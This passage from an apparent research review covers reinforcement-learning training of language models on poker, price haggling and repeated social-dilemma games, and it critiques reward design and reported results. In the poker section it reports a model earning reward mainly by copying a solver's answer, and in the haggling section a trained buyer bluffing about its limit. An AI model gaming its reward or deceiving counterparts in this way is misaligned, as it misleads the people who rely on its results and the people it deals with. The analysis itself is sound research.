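In Leduc, this model lost only 3 chips to CFR+ in 100 games and won an average of 6.8 against the four conventional programs, while the imitation-plus-regret model lost an average of 40.5. In Limit Texas Hold'em, a full-deck game with fixed bet sizes, it lost 5 chips to a neural version of CFR and won about 60 from each of the other three programs. A single hand can move up to 99 chips, so these results are also uncertain.

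The model appears to have mainly learned to call a solver. It can earn the full answer reward by copying the action the solver returns. When Dai and colleagues removed the answer reward, the model lost 54.5 chips to CFR+ in Leduc, not much better than the untrained model's 68.5. The remaining mistakes also fit this view, since the model sometimes describes its cards incorrectly in the query or plays a different action from the one the solver returned.

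A direct test would remove the solver after training and measure how many chips the model wins. Dai and colleagues report only that with intermittent access to the tool, the reasoning grades stay fairly high while factual accuracy drops first. They interpret this as a sign that the model has learned the structure of good strategy. It could equally mean that the model has learned the vocabulary, since reasoning style was only weakly related to how well the model played in the earlier experiment. The distinction hardly matters to someone who wants a strong poker player, but it matters to anyone who hopes that game training improves a model's own reasoning.

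A solver can instead serve as a teacher during training only. *SpinGPT* (2025) trains Llama-3.1-8B first on professional play and then on solver-generated hands. Whether the model learns mixed strategies depends on whether it is trained to imitate the solver or rewarded for choosing the same action. Suppose the solver calls a third of the time and folds otherwise. Imitation training favors a model that reproduces those frequencies. Under a matching reward, that model agrees with the solver only 5/9 of the time (1/9 when both call and 4/9 when both fold), while one that always folds agrees 6/9 of the time. A model that can't see the solver's current choice would therefore learn to always fold.

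### How general models play in 2026

General-purpose models have improved at poker without special training. One way to measure this is to test single decisions, as PokerBench (Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) does with 11,000 poker situations that have solved answers. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues argue in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) that handpicked situations do not cover the whole game. They instead had each model play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to equilibrium. The game was two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players choose their own bet sizes.

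They also corrected the results for luck with AIVAT, which cuts the standard deviation to a third, so one corrected hand is about as informative as ten uncorrected ones. Results are in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand) per 100 hands, and a strong professional typically wins about 5.

GPT-4 lost 136.2 big blinds per 100 hands, more than twice as much as a program that folded whenever it could. GPT-5.3 lost 16, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 30.8. Slumbot, which won the last annual computer poker competition, had lost 19.4 to the same opponent, about as much as GPT-5.3. Some of the remaining errors are elementary. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, typically by mistaking two cards of different suits for two of the same suit.

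*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reduced the losses further by adding expert advice to the prompt. A program classifies the situation by features such as the shared cards, hand strength and the betting so far. It then inserts only the relevant advice and narrows the choice to reasonable actions. The advice draws on the study of solvers, but no solver runs during play and the models' weights do not change. The table gives results against GTO Wizard AI in the same units as before.

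| Model | Ordinary prompt | With expert advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 | −5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | −8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | −8.0 |

These tests date from March and May 2026, and the models released that autumn may well play better. The tests still help in interpreting the fine-tuning results, because the three models lost about half as much or less when they had the right advice at the right moment. This suggests that much of their difficulty was in applying poker knowledge.

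Other tests let the models play each other. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, 17 models played 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables, and GPT-5.2 finished first, only slightly ahead of much cheaper models. Such a ranking depends partly on how well each model takes chips from the weakest players.

### Equilibrium play and exploiting weak players

A model that loses little to an equilibrium program may still be easy for other opponents to beat. Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. One is to choose an action that loses chips even against perfect play. The other is to choose among acceptable actions with the wrong frequencies, like a rock-paper-scissors player who always plays rock. Only the first kind loses chips against an equilibrium opponent, so the benchmark cannot detect the second. Provost and colleagues suspect that the second kind is common, because the models mix their actions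 too little and seem to reason about one hand at a time, not about all the hands they might hold. GPT-5.3, for example, re-raises before the first shared cards only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent can tell what it has.

For small games such as Kuhn and Leduc, a program can compute exploitability exactly, and a reward can penalize it directly. Dai and colleagues instead report chips won or lost, and their averages mix the skill of beating weak opponents with that of limiting losses to strong ones. In Leduc, the imitation-plus-regret model won 54 chips from Qwen2.5-3B and lost 34 to CFR+. The win mostly reflects the smaller model's mistakes, since even the untrained Qwen2.5-7B won 48.5 chips from it.

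Equilibrium play also fails to take full advantage of weak opponents. At equilibrium, a player holding the queen calls a third of the time when the opponent bets. If the opponent never bluffs, this strategy loses an average of 4/3 of a chip per bet faced, while always folding loses 1. If the opponent bets every jack, it loses an average of 2/3 of a chip, while always calling breaks even.

*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) measured how much a player can gain by adapting to an opponent. The player is a specialized neural network, not a language model. It reads earlier hands against the same opponent and trains against its own past versions and deliberately flawed players, such as one that bets nearly everything and one that nearly always folds.

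In Leduc, it won about 1.1 big blinds per hand from flawed players, roughly twice as much as a similar network trained only against strong past versions of itself. It did about as well against flawed players not used in its training and came close to breaking even against an equilibrium strategy. When the researchers hid the earlier hands, its winnings fell by half. In Kuhn poker, where a single hand reveals very little about an opponent, hiding them reduced its winnings from 0.38 to 0.09.

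A language model that plays a match of several hands can read the same kind of record in its prompt, and a reward for chips or match wins encourages the model to use that record. The regret reward does not, because it gives a move the same score against every opponent.

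## Trading and bargaining: scoring a good deal, a bad deal and no deal

A trade can leave both players richer, unlike a hand of poker, in which one player wins what the other loses. Anyone who trains a model to trade therefore has to decide whether to reward a player for any gain or only for gaining more than the other player.

Suppose a trade is worth 2 to Ann and 5 to Ben, by their private values. The table shows the trade's score under three rules. Refusing the trade scores zero under all three.

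| Scoring rule | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Own gain | +2 | +5 |
| Difference between the gains | −3 | +3 |
| Win for the larger gain | −1 | +1 |

Ann should accept under the first rule and refuse under the other two, even though the trade makes her richer.

Simple Negotiation in SPIRAL appears to use the last rule, as Li and colleagues' version does. Liu and colleagues do not explain how the game picks a winner, but the two players' rewards are always opposite, so no trade can earn both a positive reward.

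Under this rule, a trade in which Ann loses 1 and Ben loses 3 is a win for Ann. Once she is ahead, she should refuse every offer, because the lead is already worth +1 and more wealth adds nothing. While the score is level, she should accept only trades that favor her over Ben. Ben has the same reason to propose only trades that favor him, so Ann has reason to distrust any offer he makes. If both players knew each other's values, they could agree only on trades with exactly equal gains, which end in a draw, just like not trading. Because the values are private, a player can still win by guessing the other's values or by making a lopsided trade look fair. The reward thus favors probing, concealment and well-timed refusal, and gives players no reason to look for the trades that create the most value.

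Self-play does not correct this, because the reward averaged over the two seats is zero whether a model makes both sides rich in every game or never trades.

Win rates are also a poor measure of trading skill because they can rise without any practice at trading. Training on Simple Negotiation alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash from 15.6% to 39.1%. But a copy that Liu and colleagues trained only on tic-tac-toe reached 30.5%, probably because it had learned to take legal turns and finish a game.

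A model can win most of its negotiations and still earn less than players in a more even match. In a student project, *Training an Expert Negotiator*, Kolluri and Zhu (2025) fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B to divide three kinds of resources with GPT-4o-mini. Each player's reward depended on its own payoff, but a game counted as a win if the model's reward was higher than its opponent's. In the last 20 games, the model won 65% and averaged a reward of 0.41, against 0.23 for GPT-4o-mini. That was less than either player averaged when two copies of GPT-4o-mini played each other (0.47 and 0.46). The exact figures mean little because 20 games is a small sample and the training runs were unstable.

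### A four-part reward for haggling

Haggling over a price makes it easy to reward each player for its own profit. If a buyer with reservation price *b* and a seller with reservation price *s* agree on a price *p* between the two, the buyer's surplus share is (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*) and the seller's is (*p* − *s*)/(*b* − *s*). The shares add up to one, so the players have opposite interests over the price, but both benefit from agreeing because they get nothing without a deal.

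The reward must also score walking away and making an unprofitable deal. Two studies from April 2026 scored unprofitable deals differently and reached nearly opposite results.

Bergemann and colleagues drew 2,332 products from Craigslist and Amazon listings and sampled reservation prices so that about 35% of the pairings allowed no profitable deal. Players use commands to make an offer, accept or reject one, send a message, look up past prices, wait or quit. Because offers and messages are separate commands, a program can tell a binding price from one mentioned in a message. The seller posts the first price, and the negotiation lasts at most ten rounds.

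Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B first imitated negotiations that DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, had played against itself. They then trained with GRPO against a frozen GPT-4.1, which kept the task stable, and played buyer or seller at random. The reward was

*R* = 0.5 × parsing + 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency + utility

| Term | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Fraction of messages that contain a readable command | 0 to 1 |
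| Execution | Fraction of readable commands that run without error | 0 to 1 |
| Consistency | Half a point for never accepting an offer worse than one the model had rejected, half for never proposing terms worse than ones the opponent had rejected | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| Utility | Surplus share after a deal, otherwise zero | 0 to 1 |

Bergemann and colleagues' formal description of the game gives a deal made at a loss a payoff of minus infinity, but their training reward gives it a utility of zero, the same as walking away. No other term in the reward compares the price with the model's reservation price. A seller that makes no formal errors therefore scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.5 whether it sells below cost or recognizes that no good deal exists and quits.

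GRPO turns this gap into a bias toward closing deals. Suppose a good deal is possible and the model makes eight attempts without formal errors. Six end in a deal with a surplus share of 0.2, for a reward of 1.7, and two end without a deal, for a reward of 1.5. The deals get an advantage of 0.58 and the other two attempts get −1.73. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages would be practically the same if the deals had captured only 2% of the surplus, so the model learns to close deals however small the profit. When no good deal is possible, all eight attempts score 1.5 whatever the model does, so it gets no training signal to stop closing deals in those cases.

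### Imitation raised the surplus share and reinforcement learning lowered it

Bergemann and colleagues tested every version of the model on 400 pairings where a deal was possible and 400 where it was not. The table compares the original model with the model after imitation and after reinforcement learning. All figures are percentages from games against GPT-4.1 where a deal was possible. The surplus share counts only completed deals. The last column is the surplus share multiplied by the deal rate, which approximates the average utility reward.

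| Model and role | Deal rate | Surplus share | Deal rate × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 70.0 → 86.3 → 69.8 | 22.4 → 40.8 → 20.4 | 15.7 → 35.2 → 14.2 |
| 8B seller | 80.0 → 70.3 → 78.3 | 32.5 → 60.6 → 31.7 | 26.0 → 42.5 → 24.8 |
| 14B buyer | 97.3 → 71.8 → 95.5 | 23.3 → 44.8 → 22.0 | 22.7 → 32.1 → 21.0 |
| 14B seller | 97.3 → 49.3 → 99.0 | 39.4 → 58.0 → 40.2 | 38.3 → 28.6 → 39.8 |

(The paper's running text gives the original 8B buyer a deal rate of 53.5%, but the increase it reports after imitation matches the 70% in the results table.)

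When no profitable deal was possible, the original 8B seller still made a deal in 4.0% of negotiations with GPT-4.1. Imitation cut this to 0.5%, and reinforcement learning raised it back to 4.0%. Against o3-mini, an opponent not used in training, the rates were 4.0%, 0.25% and 6.5%. The drop after imitation, from 16 deals in 400 to one or two, and the later rise are both too large to be luck. The difference between 4.0% and 6.5% is ten deals and could be chance. The 14B seller stayed at or below 0.25% throughout, and buyers of both sizes almost never made this mistake.

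Bergemann and colleagues conclude that imitation teaches the model to hold out for good terms, while reinforcement learning teaches it to close because only a deal can earn utility. The 8B seller's bad deals fit this account. So does the 14B seller, which had become so selective after imitation that it closed fewer than half of the possible deals. Reinforcement learning doubled its deal rate and raised its average profit, which made up for the fall in its share of the surplus per deal.

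The other three rows are harder to explain by a bias toward closing deals. The 8B buyer closed fewer deals after reinforcement learning and got worse terms in them. For both buyers and the 8B seller, the product in the last column fell by a third or more. That product approximates the quantity that the utility term rewards, and such a bias cannot explain why a model would earn less of its own reward.

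The consistency term may have contributed. A buyer who accepts an early offer at a surplus share of 0.1 scores 1.6 if it meets all the other requirements, more than the 1.55 for a buyer who haggles to a share of 0.3 but fails one of the two consistency checks. Longer negotiations offer more chances to fail a check, so the reward can favor giving in early. The paper does not report the separate terms after training, which would show whether this happened.

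The final models are also suspiciously similar to the original ones. All sixteen deal rates and surplus shares, across both sizes, both roles and both opponents, ended within five percentage points of the original model's values, and thirteen ended within two. The original buyers also captured much more of the surplus on expensive items than on cheap ones. Imitation nearly removed this difference, and reinforcement learning restored it. Two opposing effects would have to cancel almost exactly in every condition to produce this pattern.

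According to an appendix, successful negotiations were rare in the first 20 steps of reinforcement learning, and the rate of loss-making deals was over 30% before step 40. Yet the imitation-trained 8B model closed 70% to 86% of possible deals with GPT-4.1 and broke its limit in at most 0.5% of negotiations. It would also be surprising if the 14B run had completely undone the imitation training, because it adjusted fewer than 1% as many parameters as the full model has, at a low learning rate. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning did not start from the imitation-trained weights, though nothing in the paper confirms this. The evidence for what imitation did is much stronger than the evidence for what the reward did afterwards.

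A model can hold out for a better price and still close deals. Bergemann and colleagues also ran a tournament of five commercial and open models from 2025. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its reservation price and then made large concessions. It captured 77.0% of the surplus and closed 95.6% of the possible deals, both the highest of any seller. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and had the lowest surplus share and deal rate.

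### A reward that can fall below zero

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained only the buyer. They applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a 30-billion-parameter model, without a warm start. The seller was a frozen copy of the same model. A program intercepted any seller reply with a price below cost, so the buyer could not profit from the seller's miscalculations.

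Each of the buyer's replies contains a private thought, a short message to the seller and a formal action. The buyer can send at most six replies. A completed deal earns

*R* = (budget − price) / |budget − cost|

which the program limits to the range from −1 to 1. The budget is the buyer's reservation price and the cost is the seller's. Ending without a deal scores zero. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the required format, the negotiation stops at once with a reward of −1.

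Suppose the budget is 50, the cost is 40 and the players agree on 45. The buyer's reward is (50 − 45)/10 = 0.5. Bergemann and colleagues' utility term is also 0.5, and their total reward is 2.0 if the buyer makes no formal errors. Now suppose the budget is 40, the cost is 50 and the buyer pays 50. The buyer's reward is (40 − 50)/10 = −1, but the utility term is 0 and the total is 1.5, again with no formal errors.

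| Budget and cost | Outcome | Liu, Chen and colleagues | Bergemann and colleagues: utility | Bergemann and colleagues: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 40 | Deal at 45 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 50 and 40 | No deal | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 40 and 50 | Deal at 50 | −1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 40 and 50 | No deal | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

Suppose two of eight attempts in the second situation end in a deal. With the reward of −1, the group average is −0.25. The deals score 0.75 below it and the walk-aways 0.25 above it, so the update makes walking away more likely. With the four-part reward, all eight attempts score 1.5, so the update does nothing.

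When the budget is below the cost, the reward for making a deal is always −1, although Liu, Chen and colleagues describe it as a graded penalty between −1 and 0. The seller never accepts less than cost, so the buyer's loss is at least the gap between budget and cost, and the formula gives −1 or less before the limit applies. The buyer therefore gets the same penalty whether it pays slightly too much or far too much, which does no harm when the right decision is to leave.

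### Four phases in the training of a buyer

Each training iteration used 512 negotiations, eight for each of 64 products. Over 60 iterations, Liu, Chen and colleagues tracked the deal rate, the surplus share and the opening offer as a fraction of the budget, and divided the run into four phases.

| Iterations | Opening offer | Deals and reward | The researchers' name for the phase |
|---|---|---|---|
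| 0–12 | Falls sharply from near the budget | Surplus share and reward rise | Aggressive greed |
| 12–20 | Reaches a low point | Deal rate hits its lowest level, negotiations drag on, reward stalls | Temporary deadlock |
| 20–30 | Rises slightly and settles | Deal rate recovers, reward climbs again | Rational concession |
| 30–60 | Falls again | Deal rate stays at about 90%, reward keeps rising | Advanced persuasion |

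The stall in the second phase follows from the reward. A buyer that closes 90% of negotiations and captures 40% of the surplus in each deal earns an average reward of 0.36, the same as one that closes 60% and captures 60%. The model can therefore bargain much harder without changing its average reward, as long as the lost deals offset the better prices. It makes progress again only when it finds offers that improve either its prices or its deal rate without worsening the other.

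The model learned to stay within its budget much sooner, and offers above the limit almost disappeared within the first few iterations. In negotiations where no good deal was possible, the average reward began at −0.438 and rose toward zero. Nearly every outcome in these negotiations scores either 0 or −1, so about 44% of them must have ended in a penalty at the start.

In one of the printed examples, a bottle of cologne has a list price of $70, the buyer's budget is $56 and the seller's cost is $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50. When the seller asked for $60, the buyer offered $56, said this was its maximum, and got none of the surplus. The trained buyer opened at $10. The seller replied that it could not go below $30, then turned down $25 and asked for $35. The buyer offered $30 as its final price and the seller accepted, which gave the buyer 79% of the surplus.

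Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute the last phase to increasingly sophisticated persuasion, but the example only weakly supports this. The buyer used ordinary haggling phrases, including a false claim that it could go no higher, and the seller had already named $30 after the absurdly low opening offer. A buyer could do equally well by learning how low this seller will go, regardless of what it says. Replacing the messages with bare offers would distinguish between the two explanations.

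The paper is also inconsistent about the length of negotiations. According to the main text, they grew longer in the last phase, as the buyer talked the seller down over more turns. But according to an appendix, negotiations where a deal was possible became shorter again and levelled off, and only those where no deal was possible stayed long.

### Comparison with larger models

Liu, Chen and colleagues then compared buyers on 128 products held out of training, with four negotiations per product. The table shows the trained model, its starting point and the four strongest of the other models.

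| Buyer | Reward | Deal rate | Surplus share | Offers above budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.766 | 92.0% | 83.9% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 91.8% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.354 | 84.4% | 42.9% | 0.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.342 | 91.2% | 37.0% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0.324 | 91.8% | 32.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.013 | 73.4% | 23.9% | 10.4% |

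GPT-5.4 with high reasoning, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1 closed deals at almost the same rate as the trained model, so its lead over them comes from getting much better prices. GPT-5.4 without reasoning closed fewer deals and got similarly poor prices. Size made little difference. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but captured less than half as much of the surplus as the trained model.

The test favors the trained model, however. The products were new, but the seller was the same model it had met in some 30,000 training negotiations, while the others were meeting this seller for the first time. The results therefore show that reinforcement learning found a very good response to one seller. (Against GPT-5.4 as an unfamiliar seller, the trained buyer still came first, but its reward fell to 0.408.)

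### What it costs to leave without a deal

Both studies score walking away as zero, which seems natural because a player who leaves neither gains nor loses. The score for no deal also affects how hard the model bargains when a deal is possible.

Suppose a buyer demands a share *x* of the surplus and the seller agrees with probability 1 − *x*, so greedier demands fail more often. If no deal scores −*c*, the expected reward is

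(1 − *x*)*x* − *xc* = *x*(1 − *c* − *x*)

which is largest at *x* = (1 − *c*)/2. With *c* = 0, the buyer should demand half the surplus. With *c* = 0.5, it should demand only a quarter. A penalty meant to prevent deadlock thus makes the model a softer bargainer.

A penalty for leaving without a deal can also make a loss attractive. If the budget is 50, the cost is 40 and the seller insists on 52, a buyer who pays 52 scores −0.2 under Liu, Chen and colleagues' formula. If leaving scores −0.5, the buyer should accept, unless something else enforces the budget.

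Kolluri and Zhu used a penalty of −0.5 when their players failed to agree. Their games always had a worthwhile division of the resources, so the penalty could not push a model into a deal worse than none. But it did not reliably prevent deadlock, and early versions of the model kept rejecting offers until time ran out. The problem mostly disappeared after the researchers stated the number of remaining turns in the prompt and told GPT-4o-mini to accept on the last one. In some other runs, the model sent an acceptance on every turn, even before anyone had made an offer. The calculation predicts this kind of softness, but no run used a different penalty for comparison, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that struggled with the format may have failed for simpler reasons.

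### Why one buyer improved and the other did not

The most visible difference between the two haggling studies is the penalty for bad deals. It probably explains part of why the 30B buyer almost stopped offering more than its budget, while the 8B seller went back to selling at a loss. Bergemann and colleagues also recommend an explicit penalty of this kind for future work. But their buyers rarely overpaid in the first place, and Liu, Chen and colleagues trained no seller, so neither study tests the penalty on sellers, where the problem arose.

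The penalty also cannot directly explain the difference in prices. When a profitable deal is possible, both studies reward a buyer's price with the same formula, the surplus share. Yet one buyer ended with 84% of the surplus and the other two with 20% and 22%. The rest of the four-part reward may explain some of this gap, since up to 1.5 of its 2.5 points do not depend on price, and differences in those points can obscure the reward for a better deal.

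The models also started with very different bargaining skills. The 30B buyer bargained poorly at first, opening close to its limit, so it gained quickly by lowering its first offer. Imitating DeepSeek-R1 had already taught the 8B and 14B models to hold out, so reinforcement learning had less room to improve them and could more easily make them worse. Liu, Chen and colleagues also used no KL penalty, so nothing kept their model close to its original style of play.

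Their seller was probably easier to bargain down than GPT-4.1. It was a copy of a model that bargained badly as a buyer, and in the cologne example it gave up most of the surplus within three offers. Their buyer also only had to learn to argue prices down, whereas Bergemann and colleagues' models had to learn to argue them down in some negotiations and up in others.

Model size may also matter. In Bergemann and colleagues' study, the 14B seller avoided bad deals at every stage while the 8B seller did not, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Comparing the 30B model by total parameter count is less direct, because it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

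Finally, hopeless negotiations made up about 35% of Bergemann and colleagues' sampled pairings but apparently only about 7% of the other study's test set. The 7% is an estimate based on the 30B buyer's final reward, which was 0.826 where a deal was possible, close to zero elsewhere and 0.766 on the whole test set. A buyer in the second study can therefore assume that a deal exists and concentrate on the price. To isolate the effect of the penalty, researchers would have to train the same model twice against the same seller and on the same products, once with a reward of −1 for a bad deal and once with zero.

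## Games with room for cooperation: own payoff, joint payoff and reciprocity

A buyer and a seller who haggle over one item meet only once, so neither can return a favor or punish greed later. In a repeated game players can do both, which can make cooperation profitable. Piche and colleagues built three repeated two-player games to find out which training objectives lead to cooperation. Each game is a social dilemma, in which a player gains by being selfish but both players lose if both are selfish.

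### Three social dilemmas

The first game is an iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each of ten rounds, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators score 3 points each and two defectors score 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. In a single round, a player therefore always scores more by defecting. Language models' training data contains a lot about this game, so the prompt never names it and calls the two actions A and B.

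Over several rounds, the best strategy depends on how the opponent reacts. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Against it, constant cooperation earns 30 points in ten rounds and constant defection only 5 + 9 = 14. (Defecting only in the last round earns 32, so in theory a known final round undermines cooperation. Piche and colleagues found no practical difference between training on games of fixed and random length.)

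In Split No-Comm, the players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points per unit to each player. The values are public and add up to the same total for both players, but at least one kind is worth more to one player than to the other. Both players state at the same time how many of each kind they want. If their claims for a kind add up to more than ten, they share it in proportion to the claims:

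amount received = 10 × own claim / max(10, sum of both claims)

If both players claim everything, each gets half of every kind, worth an average of 82.5 points per round. If they leave each kind to whoever values it more, and split equally the kinds they value equally, they average 127.5 points each.

Trust-and-Split applies the same rule to ten coins, but the values are private and the players can talk. In each round, the players receive different hands from rock, paper and scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, then both claim coins at the same time. Both players see the hands and claims before the next round, so they can tell whether the other lied.

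| Claims | Player with the winning hand | Player with the losing hand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claim all ten coins | 5 × 10 = 50 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 27.5 |
| Only the player with the winning hand claims coins | 10 × 10 = 100 | 0 | 50 |

A player with the losing hand who claims everything gains 5 points, and the other player loses 50. Each player has the winning hand about half the time, so two honest players average 50 points each per round, while two greedy players average 27.5. But a player only benefits from giving up the coins if the other player does the same when the hands are reversed.

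### Training on own payoff or joint payoff

Piche and colleagues first trained models in self-play to maximize their own payoff. Qwen, Llama and Gemma models became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated some of the time at first but gradually stopped. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins, which left them at 27.5 points. Lying would have gained them nothing, because an opponent that always claims everything does not act on the message.

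The payoffs explain the drift in the prisoner's dilemma. Against an opponent that cooperates with probability *c* regardless of earlier moves, defecting earns 1 + *c* points more per round than cooperating. Cooperating can earn more than defecting only if the opponent reacts to earlier moves, and the untrained models apparently did not react strongly enough.

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) also found that two copies of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, each trained on its own payoff, ended up defecting against each other. However, in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents trained with a standard algorithm learned to cooperate when they faced a varied pool of opponents, but defected when they trained only against another learning agent.

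One remedy is to reward each player with the sum of both payoffs. Each player's reward is then 100 for an honest round of Trust-and-Split and 55 for a greedy one. When models that Piche and colleagues trained this way played each other, their own payoffs averaged 49.9 points, almost the maximum. But against a model trained on its own payoff, they averaged 17.5 points while their opponent averaged 50.6.

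The summed reward discourages retaliation because it is higher when a player lets a selfish opponent win. Suppose the greedy player has the winning hand. If the other player gives up all the coins, the sum is 100, but if it claims its half, the sum is 55. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a defector produces a sum of 5, while defecting produces a sum of 2. Self-play hides this problem because both players learn to be generous. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) makes the related point that shared objectives remove the conflict that makes cooperation difficult.

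An honest player, who claims all the coins with a winning hand and none with a losing hand, averages (50 + 0)/2 = 25 points against a greedy opponent. The models averaged only 17.5, which suggests that they often claimed fewer than ten coins even with a winning hand.

### How Advantage Alignment produces reciprocity

Advantage Alignment keeps each player's own payoff as the reward but changes the update. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, developed it for small neural networks, and Piche and colleagues adapted it to language models. Player 1's reply in round *t* receives the credit

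*C*(*t*) = *A*₁(*t*) + βγ × [sum over earlier rounds *k* of γ^(*t*−*k*) × *A*₁(*k*)] × *A*₂(*t*)

- *A*₁(*t*) is the player's own advantage in the present round, which an ordinary update would use alone.
- The sum in brackets adds up the player's advantages in earlier rounds. It is positive if the game has been going well for the player. The discount factor γ, set to 0.9 or 0.96, gives older rounds less weight.
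- *A*₂(*t*) is the opponent's advantage in the present round. It is positive if the round's moves are better than usual for the opponent.
- β sets the strength of the extra term. If it is zero, only the ordinary update remains.

The extra term multiplies the player's past advantages by the opponent's present advantage, so its effect depends on both signs.

| Player's past advantages | Opponent's present advantage | Effect of the extra term on the player's present move |
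|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | More likely: the move returns a favor |
| Positive | Negative | Less likely: the move harms a good partner |
| Negative | Positive | Less likely: the move rewards a bad partner |
| Negative | Negative | More likely: the move punishes a bad partner |

Suppose the opponent defects in the first round of a prisoner's dilemma, which gives the player an advantage of −2. The player then defects in the second round, which gives the opponent an advantage of −1. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the sum in brackets is 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8, and the extra term is 0.5 × 0.9 × (−1.8) × (−1) = +0.81. The update therefore favors retaliation. If the first round had given the player an advantage of +2, the term would be −0.81 and would discourage defection.

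The three objectives differ only in the weight they give the opponent's advantage. The weight is 0 for training on own payoff and 1 for training on the sum. Under Advantage Alignment, it changes during the game and becomes negative when the player has been doing badly.

Duque and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the opponent learns to maximize its own return and chooses actions with higher returns more often. If the opponent's move in round *k* helped the player, the player should therefore make later rounds better for the opponent, so that the opponent makes that move more often. If the move hurt the player, the player should make later rounds worse for the opponent. Adding up these effects for each of the player's own moves gives the extra term.

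An earlier method, LOLA, instead calculated how the player's behavior would change the opponent's next weight update. The computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, so it can't be used for language models.

Influencing an opponent's learning does not by itself lead to cooperation. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained one model, the shaper, against another that updated its weights after every 20-round game. The shaper updated only after five such games, using its total payoff, and its prompt included a running count of past outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper steered its opponent into exploitable play. In games where the players' interests were more closely aligned, the same method led to outcomes good for both.

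Advantage Alignment also leaves the game's payoffs unchanged, and Duque and colleagues prove that the extra term is zero at any Nash equilibrium. Training can therefore still end in mutual defection. The method can only make the models more likely to learn to reciprocate before that happens.

The training program needs the opponent's rewards to calculate *A*₂. These are easy to get in self-play, where one program trains both players, but harder to get when someone else controls the opponent. After training, the model plays without seeing the other player's rewards. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) addresses the harder problem of learning to reciprocate using only an agent's own reward. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for more than two players that sums the extra terms for all the other players,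 but Piche and colleagues tested only pairs.

### Results with Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eight times on each game. The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

| Player 1 trained on | Player 2 trained on | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of payoffs | Sum of payoffs | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Sum of payoffs | Own payoff | 17.5 | 50.6 |
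| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own payoff | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Sum of payoffs | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The Advantage Alignment models earned much more with each other than greedy models did, and they lost little to greedy opponents. The greedy models averaged 30.0 points per round against them, 2.5 more than against each other. A single honest opening round would explain a difference of this size. The honest player has the losing hand half the time and then gives up coins worth an extra 50 points to the opponent, which averages 25 points per game, or 2.5 per round.

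Split No-Comm gave a similar result. The models averaged 109.8 points when playing each other, compared with 82.5 for two greedy players. Against a program that always claims everything, the models averaged 82.0 points and the program 86.5. A program that always cooperates gets only 68.3 against the same opponent, which gets 141.7.

These averages combine successful and failed runs. In each splitting game, two of the eight runs ended with greedy play, and in the prisoner's dilemma one run was unstable. If the two greedy runs in Trust-and-Split scored 27.5, the other six must have averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. Piche and colleagues trace the failures to a mismatch between the software that generated the replies and the software that trained the model. The two began to assign different probabilities to the same replies, which led to poor updates and malformed text. Some of the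 failures may therefore be due more to unstable training than to the incentive to play selfishly.

The greedy runs also affect the average results against generous opponents. In Trust-and-Split, the models earned more on average than the cooperators they played (44.9 to 37.1). If the two greedy runs exploited the cooperators as fully as models trained on their own payoff did, the other six runs split the points almost equally, about 43 to 44. The same calculation for Split No-Comm still puts the six successful runs ahead, about 131 to 114, so learning to reciprocate did not always stop the models from taking advantage of a player who never retaliates.

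Piche and colleagues then removed parts of the method and did three runs of each version. The table shows average points per round in self-play, alongside the scores for greedy and fully cooperative play.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without the alignment term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
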